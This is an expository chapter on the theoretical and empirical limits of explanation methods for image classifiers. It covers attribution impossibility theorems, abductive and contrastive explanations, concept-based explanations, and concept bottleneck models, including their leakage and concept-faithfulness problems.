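Experiments with planted cues show how explanation methods performed on particular networks and images. A proof can cover every network of a given kind, including ones not yet trained. It must state a property exactly, specify a class of models, and show that the property holds for all of them. HiResCAM's guarantee has this form because it states exactly what each cell's value means and for which networks. Nobody can prove that a map "shows what the network looked at" until someone specifies what would make that claim false.

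### Completeness and linearity

An attribution is the number a method assigns to one input feature, such as a pixel. People often trust a method more if its attributions provably obey certain rules. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied two of these rules and found that they do not help answer some of the questions people care about most.

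A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its output for a baseline $x'$, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the baseline is a collection of images, the average output over the collection replaces $f(x')$.

Linearity concerns models whose features do not interact, so that $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. A method is linear if, for these models, it gives feature $j$ the same attribution as it would for $f_j$ alone.

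Two of the most widely used methods have both properties. SHAP computes Shapley values, like those for the boat and the water, and replaces hidden features with values from the baseline. Integrated gradients, which is complete under mild smoothness conditions, adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input:

$$\Phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

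### Why the attribution can be uninformative

Suppose two models each take a single input $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first outputs $x$, and the second outputs $2x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and 1 from there on. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal that rise, so it is 1 in both models. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and doesn't change the second's.

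Two more functions show that the sign of the attribution and an attribution of zero can mislead as well:

| Output | Attribution at 1 | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Rises |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | None |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Falls |
| $x$ up to 0.5, then $1 - x$ | 0 | Falls |

The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose that a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on a feature near the input, such as "rising" and "flat". Let specificity be the probability of choosing the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of choosing the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its attributions,

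$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with ½ for each.

The proof constructs two models, one that rises near the input and one that is flat there. Away from the input, each model can bend up or down to give its average output over the baseline whatever value is needed. Completeness then gives both models the same attribution, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features. A rule that uses only the attributions therefore cannot tell the two models apart.

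This requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models to be rich enough to contain the bent functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. For linear models, which do not, the attributions do reveal how the output behaves.

### How much this matters in practice

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and given a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differs from that of the local slope at least a quarter of the time.

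They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. Those three methods are not both complete and linear, so the theorem cannot fully explain the poor results on images. Single pixels are also a severe test, since people usually ask about regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test any.

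For small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one. It is 1 in the first row of the table and 0 in the second. So a method that satisfies more axioms can be worse for a particular question than one that satisfies fewer.

A complete attribution is still true. In the one-input example, it gives the change in output between the baseline and the input, so it shows how much the output would change if the feature returned to its baseline value. It should not be read as the effect of a small change. With several features, a feature's attribution may differ even from the effect of returning that feature alone to its baseline. The water's Shapley value was 0.55, but hiding the water from the full picture lowered the probability of "boat" by 0.6, because the Shapley value also averages in the effect of hiding the water when the boat is already hidden.

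### Whether the theorem covers CAM and its relatives

CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM assign values to the cells of a hidden layer, not to pixels. To apply the theorem, one can treat the activations as the input, the later layers as the model, and zero activations as the baseline.

On networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, all three maps are complete and linear before the ReLU. But the theorem does not apply, because the later layers can only compute linear functions. The map is informative for these networks. If a cell has the value 4, increasing all its activations by 10% raises the class score by exactly 0.4, after accounting for any constant factor in the map.

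When the network has a separate weight for each cell, Grad-CAM is no longer linear. In the earlier network with weights of 2 and 0, the right cell contributes nothing, so a complete and linear method must give it zero, but Grad-CAM gives it 3. HiResCAM remains complete and linear, but the theorem still doesn't apply because the model is too simple.

With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, the later part of the network may be rich enough for the theorem, but the methods are no longer complete in general. In the network whose score had levelled off at 5, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM returned blank maps, which sum to 0 rather than to the score's rise of 5. The theorem therefore does not cover them, but this does not make them reliable, since the blank maps were wrong.

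### When equally good models disagree

A different limit appears when someone wants one ranking of features to hold for every good model trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this is impossible if correlated features can replace each other. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful**: the ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher. This only requires agreement with the attributions, which may themselves misdescribe what the model used.
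- **Stable**: the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete**: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

Suppose one good model gives $j$ a higher attribution than $k$, and another gives $k$ a higher attribution than $j$. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for the second model, where faithfulness requires $k$ above $j$. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

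Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, software that verifies every step. The theorem assumes only that the two disagreeing models exist. While checking the wider theory, which has 305 theorems in all, they found two contradictions in their original assumptions. The central argument is a few lines long, so its importance depends on how often good models disagree in practice.

In models trained on tabular data, the order of importance of two correlated features often differs from one model to another. In 50 models trained on measurements of breast tumours, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed between models 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. In a survey of 77 datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose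 order was reversed in more than 10% of the models.

The suggested remedy is to average the attributions over many models and report ties, which gives up completeness. For the perimeter and the area, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreement from 45% to 30%. The paper reports no disagreement with 50 models, but only 50 were trained, so those averages may have agreed because they contained the same models. An average also describes the collection of models and may not be accurate for the one in use.

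Caraker and colleagues say that earlier work by Bilodeau's group proved that no explanation method can have both completeness and linearity. This description is mistaken, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

#### From table columns to image regions

The theorem is purely logical, so it would hold for image regions or concepts if each model had an importance score for them. For example, of the two deep networks trained on Pascal VOC, one seems to have relied on the boat and the other on the water, so no single ranking of boat and water could be faithful to both.

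It is less clear how often this disagreement occurs among equally good image networks. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable when two features play symmetric roles in the data and the training method treats them alike. Two columns in a table can meet this condition, but a hull and the sea around it differ in shape, texture and position. A pixel is also not much like a column, because the same pixel may show a hull in one photograph and sky in another.

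The only images in the paper's main comparison of datasets are 64-pixel pictures of the digits 0 and 1. Of the 2,016 pairs of pixels, 572 had an unstable order, but the models were decision trees, not convolutional networks. For photographs, the practical approach is to train several networks and check whether they rely on the same regions. Explaining only one finished network doesn't require stability across models, and the theorem sets no limit in that case.

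### Sets that are enough for the answer

Some explanations can be proved correct because they make a more limited claim. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction when all the others stay the same. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them meets the same condition.

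Suppose a classifier labels an image "boat" if it detects water and at least one of a hull or a sail. For a photograph that contains all three, the label has two abductive explanations, {water, hull} and {water, sail}, and two contrastive ones, {water} and {hull, sail}. Removing only the hull or only the sail doesn't change the label, so a test that removes one feature at a time would miss both, but the set {hull, sail} shows that they can replace each other.

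Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive set could change the answer while the abductive set stayed fixed, which is impossible. Search algorithms use this relation to find both kinds of explanation together.

For pixels, the guarantee is strong but takes a lot of computation to prove, because a solver has to account for every possible combination of values for the remaining pixels, including combinations that no camera would produce. These methods scale poorly to large networks, and even when they work, a list of pixels is hard to interpret.

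### The same idea with concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* uses named concepts in a hidden layer, instead of pixels, as the units of explanation. The method keeps or erases each concept in a photograph's activations, then runs the rest of the network. A set of concepts is sufficient if keeping them leaves the network's answer unchanged no matter which other concepts are erased.

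With 200 concepts there are far too many combinations to try. The paper therefore assumes that the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. One run is then enough, because if the network's answer stays the same with everything outside the set erased, restoring the other concepts one at a time cannot change it.

The assumption can fail when a concept counts against the class. Suppose that a network answers "boat" whenever

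$$\text{hull} + 2 \times \text{water} - 2 \times \text{grass} > 0$$

and all three are present, with the value 1. The total is 1, so the answer is "boat". With water and grass erased, the total is still 1, so the hull passes the test as sufficient on its own. But restoring only the grass lowers the total to −1 and changes the answer.

Trained networks also violate the assumption. Up to ten other concepts were restored at random to sets that had passed the test. Across eight groups of images, the network's answer stayed the same in between 53% and 99% of checks. A set that is enough when everything else is erased may therefore not be enough when some other concepts are restored.

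Contrastive explanations are easier to verify. If erasing a set changes the answer, that run proves the set can change it. The paper shows that, for minimal sets, this check agrees with the full definition even without monotonicity. But proving that a set is minimal requires testing every smaller set inside it.

All of these results are about erasing vectors, and they assume that each vector represents the concept it is named after. The method assumes that each concept is a direction in the activations. It takes these directions from CLIP's text encoder and, if the classifier is a different model, uses a linear map between the two models' activations. It also assumes that erasing one concept leaves the others unchanged, which the erasure methods achieve only approximately. If the vector for "grass" also represents stripes, the proof still holds for that vector, but "grass" is the wrong name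 for what the network needs.

Some of the published explanations suggest that this happens. One of the most common explanations for satellite images of crops was "fairy", and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier in both cases was CLIP itself. It may have relied on something odd, but the vectors for "fairy" and "sausage" may also respond to something other than what their names suggest.

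Another difficulty is that a single image can have thousands of explanations. For satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 network mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. But a few explanations usually apply to many images, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer covered the whole group.

### Asking the model directly

A precisely stated question can often be answered by running the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for the question of whether an output responds at all to a feature. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that any response would reach at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$. The response then cannot be confined to an arbitrarily narrow part of the range. With $n$ randomly chosen values of the feature, the probability of detecting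 it is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

If $L$ and $\delta$ are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each run has a 20% chance of detecting the response, and 20 runs together have a 98.8% chance. A model that doesn't respond never causes a false alarm.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs, when the pixels vary by 5% and $L$ is 1. This is feasible for one small mark but not for every region of a photograph.

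A narrower question takes much less computation to answer. Testing whether pasting a particular hospital tag onto a particular X-ray changes the network's answer takes two runs, one with the tag and one without, and the result is certain for that X-ray. If the tag changes none of the answers for 200 randomly chosen X-rays, standard statistics give 95% confidence that it would change fewer than about 1.5% of answers for X-rays from the same source. This conclusion requires no assumptions about the network's internal workings, but it applies only to that tag, pasted in that way.

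## Models that must decide through named concepts

Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray shows whether the tag affects the classifier's output, but not whether anything else does. Someone who needs reasons for every decision may prefer a model whose reasons are part of its calculation.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin takes an explanation to be a separate model that imitates the opaque one. The imitation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original, which nobody would need. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

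An explanation can also almost always agree with the original model and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than on race itself. Rudin also shows heat maps of a husky photograph that look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

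Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The evidence is strongest for tabular data like this. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the typical head of a species, and add up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But such a network learns its own measure of similarity, so a person can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether it matched them by colour or shape.

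The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to those that try to imitate the whole model. An explanation that makes a narrower claim can be exactly right, as HiResCAM's cell values are for some networks.

A more practical reply is that many opaque models are already in use. If a hospital's network missed a tumour last year, an interpretable replacement cannot show why, because it is a different model. Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist because a finite dataset often permits many models that are about equally accurate but predict differently, and a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one. This supports the reply, since models that predict differently may well do so for different reasons. Rudin's case is a good guide to which model to adopt, but people still need to explain the models they already have. Rudin even grants that an ordinary post-hoc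 explanation would have exposed a network that picked up the word "portable" on chest X-rays.

### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which the named concepts that explain a prediction are also used to compute it. The model's prediction for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ gives the image one score per concept and $f$ computes the prediction from those scores alone.

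Suppose that $f$ is a linear layer with these class scores:

$$S_{\text{boat}} = 3\,\text{hull} + 2\,\text{water}, \qquad S_{\text{aeroplane}} = 3\,\text{wing} + 2\,\text{sky}$$

For a shipwreck on a beach, $g$ might give hull 0.2, water 0, wing 0.1 and sky 1. The boat score is then 0.6 and the aeroplane score is 2.3, so the model predicts "aeroplane". If a user sees the hull and sets its score to 1, the boat score rises to 3 and the prediction changes to "boat". The user can also see from the weights that the model counts open sky as evidence for an aeroplane, a shortcut that the bottleneck does not prevent.

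A layer can encode a concept that the network doesn't use, but a model that must decide through named concepts does use at least their scores. If "sky" has a weight of 2, changing its score must change the class score. If a network predicts concepts only as an extra output, editing them doesn't change its class prediction.

Training a bottleneck requires images with concept labels as well as class labels. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes. They trained the two parts in three ways:

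- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ learns separately from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

The table compares these models with an ordinary network. The first column gives the root mean square error in the arthritis grade. For the ordinary network, the last column gives the error of linear probes.

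| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When Koh and colleagues simulated a user who corrected some of the concept errors, accuracy rose well above the ordinary network's.

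A low concept error does not prove that $g$ detects the concept. Koh and colleagues labelled every bird of a species with the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise a crow as a whole and give "black wings" a high score without using the wings.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept. Researchers call this leakage. For example, $g$ might give "bone spur" a score of 0.8 in mild arthritis and 0.9 in severe arthritis. Both scores mean a spur is present, but $f$ can use the difference to predict the grade.

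Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an oracle that received the concept's true value. Across concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With only the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as good as its 0.42 with all ten. The oracle's error for that concept was 0.80, so the joint model's concept score must have carried much more information than the true value.

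Joint training encourages this, since any information in the scores that helps predict the grade lowers the total error. Sequential and independent models mostly stayed close to the oracle, with errors between 0.56 and 0.79. They slightly outperformed it on several concepts, perhaps because a predicted score can fall between the radiologists' grades.

Because of leakage, correcting a concept's score can change the prediction in unintended ways. In the bone-spur example, a doctor who confirms a spur by raising its score from 0.8 to 1 also pushes the prediction towards severe arthritis.

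Margeloiu and colleagues also computed heat maps for individual concept scores in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. Such maps would be expected if the models recognised the species first, but Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heat-map methods may be poorly suited to concept scores. A better test would be to repaint the wings in some photographs and check whether the wing scores change.

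### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids needing them by starting from a trained network. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A researcher freezes the network, learns a vector for each concept from roughly 100 images that contain it and 100 that don't, and measures the activations along each vector. A new final layer then learns to predict the class from these measurements, called concept scores.

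The early layers stay the same, but the new final layer can give different answers from the original network. Its weights describe only the new model, so the method is not a post-hoc explanation of the original network, despite its name.

The concept labels usually come from either a separate collection, such as Broden, or a vision-language model that labels the task's own images, much as Language-Anchored Decomposition relies on CLIP. Developers often judge the resulting model by its accuracy on the task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that this accuracy is very weak evidence that the concepts are right.

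#### Why random concepts can work

Suppose that a layer has three activations, but the third is always the sum of the other two, so $a = (z_1,\, z_2,\, z_1 + z_2)$. Take two arbitrary readings of the layer:

$$r_1 = 2a_1 + a_2 = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad r_2 = a_2 + a_3 = z_1 + 2z_2$$

If the original score for "boat" was $a_1 - a_2$, then $r_1 - r_2 = z_1 - z_2$ gives the same score. A new final layer with weights 1 and −1 therefore reproduces every answer of the original network. Someone could label the readings "hull" and "grass", and the model would seem to recognise boats by hulls and the absence of grass, although neither label means anything.

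The same argument works in general if the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions. They can then be written as $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ numbers. With $K$ random readings $r = Pa$ and $K \ge m$, the final layer can recover the original class scores $Wa$:

$$Wa = W\,U\,(PU)^{+}\,r$$

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes multiplication by $PU$. This holds only approximately, because real activations seem to lie near curved surfaces with few dimensions. For such surfaces, the number of readings needed grows linearly with $m$ but only logarithmically with the number of activations.

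Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CUB, on the small-image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on Elements, a set of computer-generated shapes. They froze a layer of random concept vectors and trained only the final layer. As they added random vectors, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and they could reconstruct the original activations more exactly. Published methods with named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors. A post-hoc bottleneck should therefore at least outperform a random one of the same size, though doing so would not show that its concepts are named correctly.

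#### Checking the concepts directly

Elements allows a direct check of concept predictions because a program records the shape, colour and texture of every object. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts of the task's images as well as possible, not if it matches what a network used. They also replaced the trained final layer with the ideal rule, which assigns the right class whenever the concepts are right.

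| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, trained final layer | Classes right, ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, the task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
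| The task's images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| The task's images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| The task's images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| The task's images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained final layer was at least 99% accurate in every row, however bad the concepts were. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, the ideal rule barely beat guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time.

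The share of correct concepts can mislead too. Grounding DINO got 85% of concepts right but often failed to find concepts that were present. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a layer that nearly always outputs "absent" is mostly right but useless for naming the object. In the second row, the share makes the concepts look worse than they were. The ideal rule still reached 99%, so the concept vectors probably ranked the concepts correctly and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

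#### Two causes of wrong concepts

One cause is that the images used to teach a concept differ from those of the task. Stripes in an abstract pattern may produce different activations from stripes on a small square. To measure the difference, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their activations. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, the estimated divergence is

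$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The divergence $d$ is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Theory on learning from one dataset and predicting on another gives an upper bound on the concept error, and this bound rises with $d$. The correlation between $d$ and the extra concept error was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden.

The measure is useful because it needs no concept labels for the task. A high value suggests a problem but does not prove one, since the classifier may separate the two sets by something unrelated to the concept, such as image sharpness.

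The other cause is systematic error in the labels from a vision-language model. If the model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the vector for "boat" will partly represent water. Let $\tilde c$ be the supplied label, $c$ the true one and $a_j$ an activation. Training on the supplied labels gives the same concept vector as training on the true ones if, for every activation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j\big] = 0$$

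Labels of "boat" on empty water violate this condition, because the error is positive exactly where the activations for water are high.

Random errors do little damage because a cut-off at ½ still gives the right answer. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the best estimate falls from 1 to 0.75 for a present concept and rises from 0 to 0.25 for an absent one. This fits the 98% in the table. Schmalwasser and colleagues present random errors as harmless because they cancel out, but strictly, random flips do not satisfy the condition either, since they always turn a present concept into an absent one and the reverse.

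They propose reporting the size of the label errors together with their average correlation with the activations. The errors of all three labelling models were significantly correlated with activations on both CUB and Elements. The correlation is a doubtful way to choose between these models. The paper prefers Grounding DINO because its correlation was lowest, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But these differences are very small, and Grounding DINO's concepts gave by far the worst result with the ideal rule.

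Wrong concepts and leakage are separate faults. The concept layer trained on true labels from the task's own images made no errors, but by one measure the model's trained final layer still used leaked information.

### Whether the concepts are present and in the right place

A user who sees "white throat" as the main reason for a prediction will expect to find a white throat in the photograph. Aysel and colleagues tested whether the top concept was present in the photograph, using a post-hoc bottleneck on CUB. For each photograph, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class (concept score times weight). According to the annotations, the top concept was present in 49.3% of the test photographs, and in 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly. In one photograph of an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

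A concept's absence from the image may be legitimate evidence for a class. If "white throat" has a strongly negative score and a negative weight, their product is positive, so the lack of a white throat supports the class, but the check counts the concept as missing. This may explain some of the failures, since when Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their scores alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time. An explanation that lists "white throat" without the sign of its score would still mislead the user.

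To check location, they drew a heat map for each concept using the CAM formula, with the concept vector in place of the class weights. They then tested whether the hottest part of the map contained the annotated centre of the body part, such as the throat. The last column gives the result expected from a randomly placed region.

| Share of the image counted as hot | Body part inside, top concept | Random region |
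|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50.0% |

The maps were only slightly better than random regions, and since birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, a fixed region in the centre might do as well as the maps. When a hot cell is away from the throat, the map cannot show a user where the throat is, but the throat may still have had an influence because each cell draws on a large patch of the photograph.

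### A bottleneck for images and text

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the trained final layer that makes random concepts so effective. Their model adds two concept layers to a frozen CLIP, one for images and one for text. For the class "crane", the text layer estimates how strongly each concept belongs to the word, and the image layer estimates how strongly each concept appears in the photograph. The model sets negative strengths to zero so that the absence of a concept can't count as evidence. It then multiplies the two strengths for each concept and adds up the five largest products.

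On ImageNet, with 4,751 concepts, this model was 81.74% accurate, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP. When Shi and colleagues kept only the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction, accuracy was still 79.16%. It was 54.91% when they kept three drawn at random from those that had contributed positively. Removing the top three lowered accuracy to 12.87%, while removing three random ones lowered it to 47.80%.

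These results show that a few concepts account for most of each decision, so a short list of them is a fair summary of the calculation. This is unsurprising in a model that adds up only five products. Like concept deletion scores, the results don't test whether the concepts' names are accurate.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the concept names. Shi and colleagues slightly raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had marked as present in each image. Accuracy rose to 87.06% on ImageNet, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. After they shuffled which label went with which score, the same change gave only 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, so the match between labels and scores mattered.

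However, the detector labelled each training image from a list of possible concepts based on the image's true class. If the test labels were produced the same way, they partly revealed the true class, and shuffling them would also have removed that information. When Shi and colleagues replaced all the scores with the detector's labels, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 49.41%. They attribute the drop to incomplete labels and the loss of the scores' magnitudes. It also means that the model depends on more information in its scores than which concepts are present. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that checking the meaning of every concept remains an open problem.

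### What building concepts in guarantees

A concept bottleneck guarantees that the prediction depends on the image only through the concept scores. This guarantee holds for every image and is stronger than what a heat map or a probe offers. If the final layer is linear, a user can also see exactly how much each score added to the prediction and how correcting a score would change it.

It does not extend to the part of the model that computes the concept scores, which is still an ordinary network. The score for "hull" may come from the water, just as the class score for "boat" did. But a wrong concept score is easier to recognise than a wrong reason for a class score, because a person can check whether a photograph shows a hull. Photographs of boats on land and of empty sea would test the hull score.

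For a new high-stakes system, it therefore makes sense to pay for separate concept labels on each of the task's own images and to train the final layer on the true concepts. This independent training removes the main incentive for leakage, although it lowered accuracy on CUB. If the concept list leaves out something the task needs, the developers can add concepts or accept lower accuracy. Giving the final layer other information from the image would recover some accuracy, but the concept scores would no longer account for the whole prediction.
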